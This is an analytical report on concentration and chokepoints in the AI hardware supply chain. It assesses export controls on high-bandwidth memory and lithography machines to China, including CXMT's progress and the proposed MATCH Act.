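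Each figure also has a confidence grade. "Measured" figures come from official statistics or a direct count, and "derived" figures are calculated from measured ones. "Modeled" figures are estimates with stated assumptions. "Proxy" figures stand in for something the source did not measure, as when cloud revenue is used in place of installed computing capacity.

| Step | Largest share | Counted by | HHI |
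|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | Firm | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | Firm | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | Firm | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (SK Hynix) | Firm | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | Country | 6,241 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | Firm | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | Country | 8,100 |
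| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | Country | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | Country | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | Firm | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply from AI models towards raw materials, and that competition authorities can do least about the most concentrated steps because these are under foreign or state control. The broad pattern is clear, but EUV lithography, in the middle of the chain, has the highest concentration score, and copper mining, near the bottom, scores only 1,206.

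Part of the rise also comes from measuring concentration by country instead of by firm. The index for cloud services is 1,410 when Amazon, Microsoft and Google are counted as three competitors. All three are American and together hold 63% of the market, so an index by country would be at least 63², or nearly 4,000.

For AI models the difference is larger still. Akimitsu counts the organisations that released frontier models in 2025 and gets an index of about 490, which suggests a very competitive market. Counting by home country instead gives about 5,500 for 2026, though this is based on only 23 models released by July. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones 68, which gives a country index of at least 4,000. A customer who falls out with one American developer can go to another, but would probably have to turn to China if the US government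 wanted to cut them off.

The figures for models are also among the weakest in the study. Counting releases gives a minor model the same weight as the best one. The usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, so they leave out customers who deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of usage on that platform in July 2026. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them, so this share doesn't give China a matching power to cut users off.

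The cloud figure measures revenue, so a provider can appear larger because it charges more, and accelerators that a company keeps for its own use aren't counted. The figures for packaging and memory come from market-research firms, whose estimates can change from quarter to quarter.

The scores for packaging, rare earths, graphite and cobalt, which are among the highest, also add no information beyond the largest share, because they are simply that share squared. They are still close to the true values. Even if one rival held the entire remaining 10% of advanced packaging, the index would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200.

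### Why a cheap input can be dangerous

A dominant supplier can raise its price, but for most materials in AI hardware this is a minor danger. Akimitsu explains why with the input's cost share, θ:

θ = (price of the input × quantity used per product) / total cost of the product

If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ times 1%. Suppose gallium makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. If its price rose tenfold and the chipmaker used as much as before, the chip would cost 0.9% more to make. The chipmaker would pay the higher price, but without any gallium it couldn't make the chip at all.

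China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. For a chipmaker, the price mattered less than whether the metal would arrive.

Ranking inputs by spending would put some of the most dangerous dependencies near the bottom. The world produced only about 909 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025, against 29 million tonnes of refined copper. Electricity is a partial exception, since it is the largest operating cost of running a model and a higher price does hurt. But hardware costs much more, and the wait for a grid connection often delays new data centres.

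### What a cut-off costs

Most buyers have some alternative supplier, and the harm from a cut-off depends on how good that alternative is. Economists often describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 5, a 1% rise in one supplier's price relative to another's makes customers buy about 5% less from the first relative to the second. A higher σ means the suppliers' products are closer substitutes.

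Suppose that a buyer combines versions of an input from several suppliers, and that σ stays constant and is above 1. Let *p*ᵢ be the price that supplier *i* charges and *a*ᵢ a weight for how useful its version is. The cost *P* of one unit of the combined input is then given by:

*P*^(1−σ) = *a*₁*p*₁^(1−σ) + *a*₂*p*₂^(1−σ) + …

Each supplier's term, as a fraction of the sum, equals its share of the buyer's spending on the input. If a supplier with share ω stops selling and the others keep their prices, a fraction 1 − ω of the sum remains:

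*P*(after)^(1−σ) = (1 − ω) × *P*(before)^(1−σ)

Raising both sides to the power 1/(1−σ) gives the increase in unit cost:

*P*(after) / *P*(before) = (1 − ω)^(−1/(σ−1))

| Share of the supplier that stops selling | Unit cost multiplied by, if σ = 5 | Unit cost multiplied by, if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 85% | 1.61 | 6.67 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 100 |

With an elasticity of substitution between suppliers (σ) of 5, losing a supplier with a tenth of the market raises the buyer's unit cost by 3%. When a supplier's share rises from 85% to 95%, the cost increase from losing it grows by half the original unit cost. A supplier's power therefore rises steeply as it approaches full control of the market, which is why even a small rival matters.

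Clayton and colleagues have the same expression in their measurement of American and Chinese power, where it gives the rise in the price of foreign inputs after a dominant country withholds its own. They then allow for home-made alternatives. Let *m* be the share of spending that goes to imports, and τ the elasticity between home-made and imported versions. Unit cost is then multiplied by:

(1 − *m* + *m*(1 − ω)^((τ−1)/(σ−1)))^(−1/(τ−1))

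The elasticity of substitution between domestic products and imports (τ) is set at half the elasticity between imports from different countries (σ), because a domestic product is assumed to be a worse substitute for an import than another import is. If σ is 5, half of spending goes to imports, and the dominant country supplies 95% of those imports, then losing that supplier raises unit cost by a factor of 1.32. Without a domestic alternative, the factor would be 2.11. This is why a cut-off hurts a large economy with many industries of its own less than a small one.

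The model's last step converts higher costs into lost profits, and it can understate the loss from inputs that make up little of a firm's spending. The simplified version weights each sector by its share of total spending, and a 1% rise in a firm's overall input cost cuts its profit by about 4%. Suppose an input accounts for a thousandth of a firm's spending and 99% of it comes from one country. With σ at 5 and no domestic version, the model gives a loss of only about 0.5% of profit. In the model, the firm can partly make up for the missing input by using more of the others. A chipmaker that has run out of gallium can't do this, so for such inputs an analyst should estimate how much production would stop.

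The calculation covers the medium run, after firms have had time to reorganise, so the loss in the first weeks could be much larger. It also assumes that the remaining suppliers can meet the extra demand without raising their prices. This assumption may be reasonable for a small country, but it probably understates the damage to a buyer as large as China.

The least certain number is σ. Clayton and colleagues call it notoriously difficult to estimate. They use 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, and the low value for finance helps explain why they find American power there to be so large. For a narrow input such as a coating machine, there may be no past price changes from which to estimate σ. Yet σ can matter more than market share. At a share of 85%, lowering σ from 5 to 2 quadruples the cost. An analyst with limited time would learn more by asking engineers what they would use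 if they lost a supplier than by finding out whether that supplier has 85% or 88% of the market.

The formula stops giving a usable answer when no substitute exists. As ω approaches 100%, the cost rises without limit. As σ falls towards 1, even a supplier with a small share gains the power of a monopolist, because nobody can produce without some of what it sells. In practice, the buyer stops producing and loses the value of everything it would have made from the day its supplies run out until it has a replacement.

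### How the measurements go wrong

A market drawn too broadly makes dependence look smaller than it is. The five largest makers of wafer-fabrication equipment have 70% of sales, according to Akimitsu. If they split this equally, they would add only 980 to the concentration index, well below the threshold for high concentration. But in Lin's narrower categories, two American companies made all the electrochemical coating tools. A category may be too broad if its score is moderate but customers can name a product in it with only one or two sources. A market can also be drawn too narrowly, since every company has 100% of the market for its own brand. Evidence that customers have switched between two products, and what it cost them, helps settle where to draw the boundary.

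Dependence on a lower-tier supplier is hard to notice because the companies it supplies look independent until they all stop production at once. TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete to make advanced chips, but all three need ASML's EUV machines. Analysts who stop tracing a supply chain too early can even identify the wrong country as the chokepoint. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73% of the world's cobalt, but China, which has almost no cobalt ore, refines 79% of it.

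Analysts often use a supplier's share of sales because they have no figures for its capacity. This can mislead them about the effects of a cut-off, because the remaining suppliers may turn new customers away or, less often, idle plants may start up and fill the gap. A rival with 10% of sales can't help a refused buyer if it has already sold everything it can make for the next two years. A firm that sells none of the product may be able to help if it could start making it. Western refineries, for instance, process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium dissolved in it. Analysts need to find out how much more each supplier could deliver, how soon, and whether it has already promised that output to someone else.

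If production continues after deliveries stop, the analyst has probably overlooked a stockpile. A stock of *S* lasts *S*/(*u* − *r*) months, where *u* is the amount a factory uses each month and *r* is the amount it can still buy. A factory that has 60 tonnes, uses 10 tonnes a month and can still buy 2 can run normally for seven and a half months. If it can arrange a replacement within six months, the cut-off may do little harm. If that takes two years, the factory will run at a fifth of its normal output for sixteen and a half months.

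Machines that a factory already owns work somewhat like a stockpile, since they keep producing after sales of new ones stop. How long the machines last also depends on the supplier, so Bromley and colleagues ask what a user still needs from the supplier after the purchase, such as maintenance, software updates or a licence.

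## Testing whether a point can be held

A buyer can depend on a supplier and still be impossible to cut off. By the end of the Cold War, Western governments could no longer keep personal computers from the Soviet Union, because so many shops sold them to anyone who could pay. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of American export controls, classed such computers among the "commodities" that no government could control.

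A control can also work at first and then lose its effect because the target stockpiles the input, smuggles it or learns to make it. After finding a strong dependence, an analyst still has to determine whether suppliers can keep the target from getting the input, and for how long.

### Five questions with observable answers

| Question | Where to look | Sign that control won't last |
|---|---|---|
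| Can suppliers exclude the buyer? | Number of makers, resellers and users | The public can buy the input in shops |
| Can anyone detect and count transfers? | Sales records, serial numbers, size of the item | Buyers can hide useful amounts inside other goods |
| Is there foreign availability? | Quality and spare capacity of makers outside the control | One of them can supply a comparable product |
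| How many governments must agree? | Where the makers are and whose law covers them | A government whose consent is necessary wants the sales |
| How long would domestic replacement take? | The target's own output, and how much of it works | Its makers sell a usable version in volume |

The questions about exclusion and counting come from a National Academies study. It says that governments can control exports of an item only if it has modest numbers of suppliers and users, governments can control what those suppliers and users do, and its units are traceable or hard to hide. The number of users matters because each of them could resell the item, and a diversion is more likely to go unnoticed when there are more of them.

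By 1991, American law already included a test of foreign availability, which required the government to lift a control if the item was available in substantial quantities from countries outside CoCom, the body through which Western allies coordinated their controls. The National Academies thought this test covered only part of the problem, since an item made only by allies could still be too common or too easily hidden to control.

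Sastry and colleagues (2024) used similar reasoning to explain why governments can regulate AI more easily through computing power than through data or algorithms. Ansari (2026) summarizes the argument in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: computing power is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, excludable because governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and quantifiable because people can count the calculations a training run uses.

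But Ansari also points out that export controls depend on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and notice when a dealer diverts it through a third country. The controls themselves provide no way to do either. An analyst should therefore look for evidence that someone is actually counting transfers, not just an argument that it is possible.

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" to consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well they would limit its spread. According to the web page of BIS's Emerging Technology Division, which applies this section, officials also assess the supply chain and foreign availability. These criteria are sensible, but the Act sets no thresholds, so two officials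 could follow it faithfully and disagree about the same item.

None of these criteria covers how long a control should last. The National Academies found that, on average, the West had been unable to stay more than eight years ahead of the Soviet Union in technology. They suggested that items come off the CoCom list eight years after their first commercial shipment unless every member voted to keep them on. China has a bigger economy and more foreign suppliers than the Soviet Union had, so eight years may be too long for many inputs. The block on EUV sales to China has lasted nearly that long, since 2019.

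### Weighing a control against its cost

Some items can be controlled but aren't worth controlling. In the National Academies' method, defence and intelligence officials first rank the items that worry them, considering both the risk and whether controls would work. They then divide a fixed number of points, such as 1,000, among the items, which forces them to choose. Under the system at the time, the officials had no reason to leave anything off the list, and nobody could tell which items they cared about most.

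Other officials estimate how much each control would harm trade and foreign relations, and the president's guidance sets how much weight that harm gets. In an example from the National Academies, item R scores 113 points for risk, the third highest of five, but 470 for the harm a control would do. If that harm counts half as much as risk, the net benefit of controlling R is 113 − 0.5 × 470 = −122, so the government should let the trade continue. Item A scores only 53 on both measures, but its net benefit is 26.5, which is positive but close enough to zero to need a second look. The study recommends using such calculations to aid judgement and warns against following them slavishly.

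Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) make the same separation in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, which charts five technologies by how feasible and how desirable controls on them would be. Controls on computer vision were desirable but infeasible, because the technology is mostly software and already widespread. Controls on quantum computing were feasible for a while, but the security risk wasn't clear enough to outweigh the benefits of private development.

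Only hypersonic technology, used in very fast missiles, passed both tests, and only if the aim was to keep more countries from getting it. Denial could do little to hold back China and Russia, which already had advanced programmes. Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that the chart is subjective, but it shows how changing the aim can reverse the answer. They also thought the most powerful governments and companies would consider controls on AI as a whole neither feasible nor desirable, so an analyst should test narrower inputs, such as memory.

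### When one country sells what another refuses

American, Dutch and Japanese firms have more than 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment. CSET warns that if the three governments don't coordinate, China may buy from whichever country still sells. A country that refuses to sell then loses revenue without depriving China of much. Each government can gain by letting its firms sell while the others refuse, and a government that refuses alone will soon hear complaints from its own industry.

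One country acting alone may achieve little, as the cost formula for a cut-off shows. Micron, the only American maker of high-bandwidth memory, has about 18% of world sales. Suppose Chinese buyers had bought from each maker in proportion to its share of world sales, and the elasticity of substitution was 5. If only Micron stopped selling to them, and its South Korean rivals filled the gap without raising prices, the buyers' costs would rise by 5%. If the South Korean makers stopped too, no large supplier would be left.

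The 2018 Act pushes the United States to seek partners by requiring the State Department to propose each technology identified under section 1758 to the relevant international control bodies. If a body hasn't listed the technology after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies continuing the control alone. The section doesn't end the control automatically, so the United States could go on bearing the cost of a control that other suppliers ignore.

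The United States can also extend its law to foreign producers through the foreign direct product rules. Fewer governments then legally have to agree, but allied governments can still lobby for exemptions or enforce the rules half-heartedly. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* concluded that the success of the December 2024 controls, which added high-bandwidth memory, depended on partners' cooperation.

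### High-bandwidth memory

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimates that HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip, and every major designer, including Huawei, uses it. Earlier American controls had covered finished accelerators and chipmaking equipment. On 2 December 2024 BIS added HBM to limit how many accelerators China could make for itself.

HBM does well on **exclusion**. According to the Reuters article *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, SK Hynix had 50% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. The concentration table gives different shares but lists the same three suppliers. They sell mainly to a few chip designers.

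**Number of governments.** The United States can impose export controls alone, at least in law. KBS World's *Hàn Quốc ứng phó với biện pháp kiểm soát xuất khẩu*, a Vietnamese-language report from South Korea's public broadcaster, gives the South Korean trade ministry's view that the US foreign direct product rules can cover memory made in South Korea. The ministry said companies could adapt their exports to the rule and arranged meetings to advise them, without announcing any resistance.

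The control has been weakest at detection and counting. American officials signalled for nine months that it was coming, and in that time Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million stacks of Samsung memory, according to AI Frontiers. Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million in the month before the rule took effect on 31 December. These purchases broke no rule because the control was not yet in force. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million accelerators.

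The rule also applied only to separate memory stacks, not to those already built into a chip. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung memory loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. The research firm SemiAnalysis judges that this has stopped, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. The revenue figures are useful evidence, but they came from company accounts after the memory had shipped.

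**Foreign availability.** No large maker of advanced memory operates outside the control. Chinese companies can still get it inside finished accelerators, since BIS now considers licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case. According to AI Frontiers, the H200 has much higher memory bandwidth than Chinese alternatives. Licensed sales would weaken a policy of limiting China's total computing power, though they wouldn't help Huawei make more chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 changes little here. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) shows that the rule's new data-centre control leaves out the list entry for memory sold separately, which data centres seldom buy.

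China's main contender to replace foreign HBM with a domestic supply is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built. Forecasts about CXMT have been wrong in both directions. *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that the company had started on HBM2, an old generation, about two years early. *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* (DIGITIMES, October 2025) reported that CXMT had delivered samples of the newer HBM3 and planned large-scale production for 2026. At the time, analysts put it three to four years behind the leaders.

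That production is late. By August 2026 CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, and the chip designers T-Head and Cambricon were testing it, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

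The problem is the quality of CXMT's HBM3E chips. Reuters' sources said in October that only 20–30% of them were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and that they performed more like HBM3. At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to make four chips for each usable one, compared with about 1.4 at SK Hynix. CXMT still expected to begin limited production by the end of the year.

A company that accepts such waste probably has customers with few other choices. Reuters also found that HBM can cost Chinese chipmakers several times more through unofficial channels. That premium is better evidence of a shortage than the 20–50% price increases on accelerators from Huawei and others, because memory became more expensive everywhere in 2026. SK Hynix had an operating margin of almost 80% in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*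 (2026).

CXMT can afford to keep trying. It took in 269 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 and raised another 66.6 billion by selling shares in July. Access to machines limits it more than money does. TrendForce's *CXMT's Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025) reported that new American rules in January 2025 covered all of CXMT's production processes and that American equipment suppliers began withdrawing their staff the next month. TrendForce expected lower output, but CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the rules did not stop it from growing in ordinary memory.

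Coordination is harder for chipmaking equipment than for memory. The December 2024 rules exempt equipment makers in Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. According to AI Frontiers, BIS also left CXMT off the Entity List after heavy Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China. CXMT is only on a Pentagon list that does little to restrict its business. According to Ko's *美 공화당 중진 "中 창신메모리 제재해야"…삼성·SK하이닉스 경쟁사에 칼 겨누나*, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department in November 2026 to add CXMT to the Entity List, but the department had not done so. One analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT probably already has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

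### The verdict on memory

Democracies can hold high-bandwidth memory as a chokepoint on China's accelerator production, probably until about 2028, though that date is a rough estimate. CXMT plans to expand in 2027, but its yields are starting very low and it may then run short of machines. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Technologies, a research firm, told The Korea Times that the remaining gap is "hard to close". The control will probably be less useful in the 2030s.

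The source of Huawei's memory is the first thing that could overturn this verdict. Downing reports that Huawei ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. If the memory comes from the stockpile, it will run out, but if a Chinese factory is making it in quantity, China is further along in replacing foreign HBM than CXMT's yields suggest.

CXMT's progress is easier to follow. If it reached a yield of 50% and sold HBM3E in volume to several designers, it would need to make only 1.4 times as many chips as SK Hynix for the same usable output, instead of 2.8 times. A state-backed industry could tolerate that extra production. Progress in Chinese machinery would make the change more durable. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* names three Chinese companies developing tools to assemble the stacks.

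The price on unofficial channels is another measure to watch. If it falls close to what buyers elsewhere pay, either smuggling has become easy or Chinese buyers no longer need the foreign product. The control would also lose much of its purpose if BIS licensed so many H200s that Chinese AI companies no longer cared how many accelerators Huawei could make.

### Hopeless controls and harmless leaks

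A government can waste effort trying to control something it cannot hold. The exporter loses sales, officials spend time on licences, and the target gets the item anyway. This happened with personal computers, and it may happen with model weights, since they are files that anyone with access can copy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of some of the most advanced models, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the requirement in November 2026. BIS had already said it would not enforce the rule, and it withdrew the whole rule, so this episode can't show whether a control on weights would have worked.

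A control that lets some goods through can still be worthwhile if it delays a rival long enough for the government's purpose. The National Academies thought that even a "very leaky" system would probably slow the Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology to some extent. Gallagher and colleagues found that denial had slowed determined buyers but rarely stopped them, and that it had also led them to develop their own technology.

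An analyst can judge how much a leak matters by comparing it with the shortage that remains. Suppose Chinese designers want 10 million stacks of HBM a year, smuggle in 1 million and get 2 million from domestic makers. They are still 7 million short, so the control works well despite the smuggling. If domestic output rises to 8 million, the same amount of smuggling leaves them only 1 million short, and the control does little. In this example, growth in Chinese production weakens the control far more than smuggling does.

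Stockpiling can weaken a control more than smuggling does, although stockpiles can be used up. Chinese companies reportedly bought 13 million memory stacks before the control began, enough to cover a shortage of 7 million a year for nearly two years. AI Frontiers therefore recommends announcing future controls with very little notice, even if some allies have not yet agreed. That could work for memory, because American law covers all three large makers. It is riskier for chipmaking machines, because Japan and the Netherlands could let their own companies make the sales that American firms had to refuse.

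## Chipmaking machines

A country that can't buy enough AI accelerators or memory has to make its own, and China does so mostly with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Lithography machines are the hardest of these to replace. The Netherlands bars sales of EUV machines to China. By December 2026 the US Congress was close to restricting the older immersion DUV machines as well, and engineers disagreed about whether this would hold China back or help it.

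### Printing a circuit with light

To print a circuit, a factory coats a silicon wafer with light-sensitive photoresist and projects light onto it through a mask, a stencil of the circuit's pattern. The factory then washes away the photoresist that the light softened, and an etching machine carves the pattern into the silicon underneath, as Hacker's *How ASML took over the world* explains. The factory repeats this for each layer of the chip.

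The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure depends mainly on the wavelength of its light, λ, and its numerical aperture, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather:

smallest half-pitch = *k* × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The factor *k* depends on how well the factory controls the process, and for a single exposure it can't go below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and their film of water raises NA to 1.35. With *k* at 0.265, the half-pitch is 38 nanometres. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* gives the same figure for the smallest feature ASML's DUV machines can make. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so at the usual NA of 0.33 and the same *k*, the half-pitch is about 11 nanometres.

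EUV light is hard to make and to direct. *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), describes a laser that produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses.

A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. It prints every second line, shifts the pattern slightly, and prints the lines in between. This is called multi-patterning, and it is how China's SMIC makes "7-nanometre" chips on immersion machines. (The name refers to a generation of chips and doesn't measure any part of them.)

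Multi-patterning takes time. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers need two to four exposures each. They estimate that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion-machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

Forming a single layer with two exposures also demands very precise alignment. The NXT:1980i, the ASML model that China has bought most, can place a pattern to within about 2.5 nanometres, while SemiAnalysis gives 1.5 for the newer NXT:2100i. An error of that size between exposures makes one gap between wires too narrow and the next too wide, which can ruin the chip.

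More of the chips therefore fail. Unnamed industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times put the yield, the share of usable chips, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. If both these insiders and Fedasiuk and Torres are right, each usable Chinese chip takes three to four times as many hours on an immersion machine. The next generation, SMIC's 5-nanometre process, is harder still. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20% and costs 40–50% above TSMC's.

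### From EUV to older machines

CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019) ranked lithography as the primary chokepoint in chipmaking. It put deposition (laying down thin films), etching and process control (measuring and inspecting wafers) second. It also predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, and that forecast still looks sound seven years later.

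The Dutch bar on exporting EUV machines to China came early, in 2019. The first commercial electronics with chips made by EUV date from the same year, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). But by 2022 SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made without EUV, and governments turned to restricting the machines it had used.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023. That September the Dutch government began requiring licences for the NXT:2000i and better models, which in effect stopped their sale to China. It added the NXT:1980i a year later but still approves some sales. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that most Chinese companies can buy the less advanced immersion machines because the controls on them cover only particular firms. A barred firm may then get one from a company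 that isn't barred.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would close much of this gap. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main parts. One would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. The other names SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, and would set a presumption of denial for equipment, spare parts and servicing at any of their plants. An early version also banned cryogenic etching machines, which carve wafers at very low temperatures, but lawmakers dropped that provision.

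The Act gives the US government 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls. The Senate version allows up to 90 more, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If talks fail and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department must restrict foreign machines itself. It could do so through the foreign direct product rules, since ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources from Cymer in California.

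In early December 2026 the Act was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. That bill has passed every year for half a century, but Congress had not released the text or held the final votes. Support for the Act had grown during a scandal in which Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and returned 11 days later.

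Eastland also reports that negotiators softened the servicing provision, so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. This may change little, because the Senate version already combined a licence requirement with a policy of denying the licences. If the final text keeps that policy, ASML should expect its applications to be refused.

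### What the toolmakers would lose

ASML got 29.1% of its revenue from China in 2025 and expects about 20% in 2026. Estimates of its losses under the Act vary because they cover different kinds of revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that servicing in China brings in $1–1.5 billion a year and that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief warns in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. Servicing in China brings in less than 5% of ASML's revenue, so his figures presumably include lost sales of new machines.

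American companies have more to lose from a wider ban. Tom's Hardware reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together sold almost $19 billion of equipment to China in their 2025 financial years, more than 30% of revenue at each. These sales help pay for the research that keeps the companies ahead of Chinese rivals. The Act would also affect other industries, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, used in cars and household electronics, and couldn't expand production without more DUV machines.

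### How many AI chips could China make?

The main evidence for a ban comes from *DUV Immersion Lithography*, a 2026 study by Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new Washington think tank. Brown and Khan both favour the ban, and Khan helped write American export controls while in government.

They estimate that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion machines between 2012 and early 2026, including about 270 of the NXT:1980i. Brown told ChinaTalk that imports ran at about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, close to two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* notes that nobody can reconstruct these numbers from ASML's accounts, but they are plausible. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, which would make China's share about 70% and 68%. The House Select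 Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* also found that most of those sold in 2024 went to China.

Brown says that if imports stopped, China could not match American production of AI chips through 2035. Even if it used every machine for AI chips, it would produce only about a tenth as many. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* projects a much wider gap, with China making roughly a hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. The two figures are compatible if China devotes about a tenth of its capacity to AI. Brown thinks that if imports continued at the 2024–25 rate, China could nearly match American production in about ten years, but only if American growth also slowed and China prioritized AI.

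That import rate may be too high. China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, and IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC already have enough machines for three years of expansion. Chinese companies probably rushed some of their 2024 and 2025 purchases to buy before the rules tightened. If the rate is too high, China is less likely to reach parity, but a ban would also block fewer machines.

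The study also assumes that China will learn to make the other machines it needs, so that only lithography limits its chip production. Lithography isn't the limit today. According to World Journal's *美智庫籲美及盟友 「全面禁止」向中國出口DUV設備*, Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i, in a factory with enough supporting equipment, could support production of more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators a year. Fedasiuk and Torres put Huawei's target for 2026 at 1.6 million logic dies (the separate pieces of silicon in an accelerator). Each 910C uses two, so that is enough for 800,000 accelerators, which would require only eight machines.

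Even if the real output per machine were a fifth of the estimate, 40 machines would be enough, and China has more than 300. Something else must be holding Huawei back, such as yields, memory or other equipment. A ban on new immersion machines would therefore have little effect on Chinese AI in 2027 or 2028. It would matter more in the 2030s, if China has solved its other problems by then.

### Who services the machines already in China

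ASML's engineers also maintain the machines it has sold. Tom's Hardware reports that current rules let them do basic maintenance in China, but not upgrades that would improve performance beyond narrow limits. Fedasiuk and Torres say the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. They want governments to stop this maintenance for machines that can make near-frontier chips, because those machines could otherwise run indefinitely. IO+ reports that yields would start to fall within 12–18 months of ASML's departure.

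The most detailed case against this comes from @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years' experience in lithography. In *Lithography War*, the engineer expects a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, to take over some 350 machines worth more than $25 billion. Aishengna could take them apart to copy the components. It would also gain access to the machines' operating data, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the factories can't see. Hindustan Times adds that Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff.

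The engineer also thinks that selling China some older machines keeps Chinese competitors out of the market for good, because factories won't risk production on an untried machine while they can buy ASML's. Some evidence supports this. SMIC, which can't buy new immersion machines from ASML, has been testing a Chinese one. But CXMT is also due to receive a Chinese machine, even though it has been able to stock up on ASML's. Foreign sales probably slow Chinese toolmakers down but don't keep them out of the market.

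John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and supports the Act, answers that Beijing will "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out. China already owns the machines and can dismantle them whether or not ASML services them. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue that physical access can speed up learning about components but can't supply the experience, supplier relationships and maintenance skills needed to make a competitive machine. They were writing about EUV, but their argument also helps the Act's supporters.

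This answer is good on the machines but weaker on the staff, who have some experience that engineers can't gain by dismantling a machine. People in China's EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. The Act's supporters also need to explain how losing servicing would affect AI production. If a few dozen machines are enough for Huawei's chips, Chinese factories could keep those machines running with parts from the other 300, and the shortage would affect makers of phone and car chips first.

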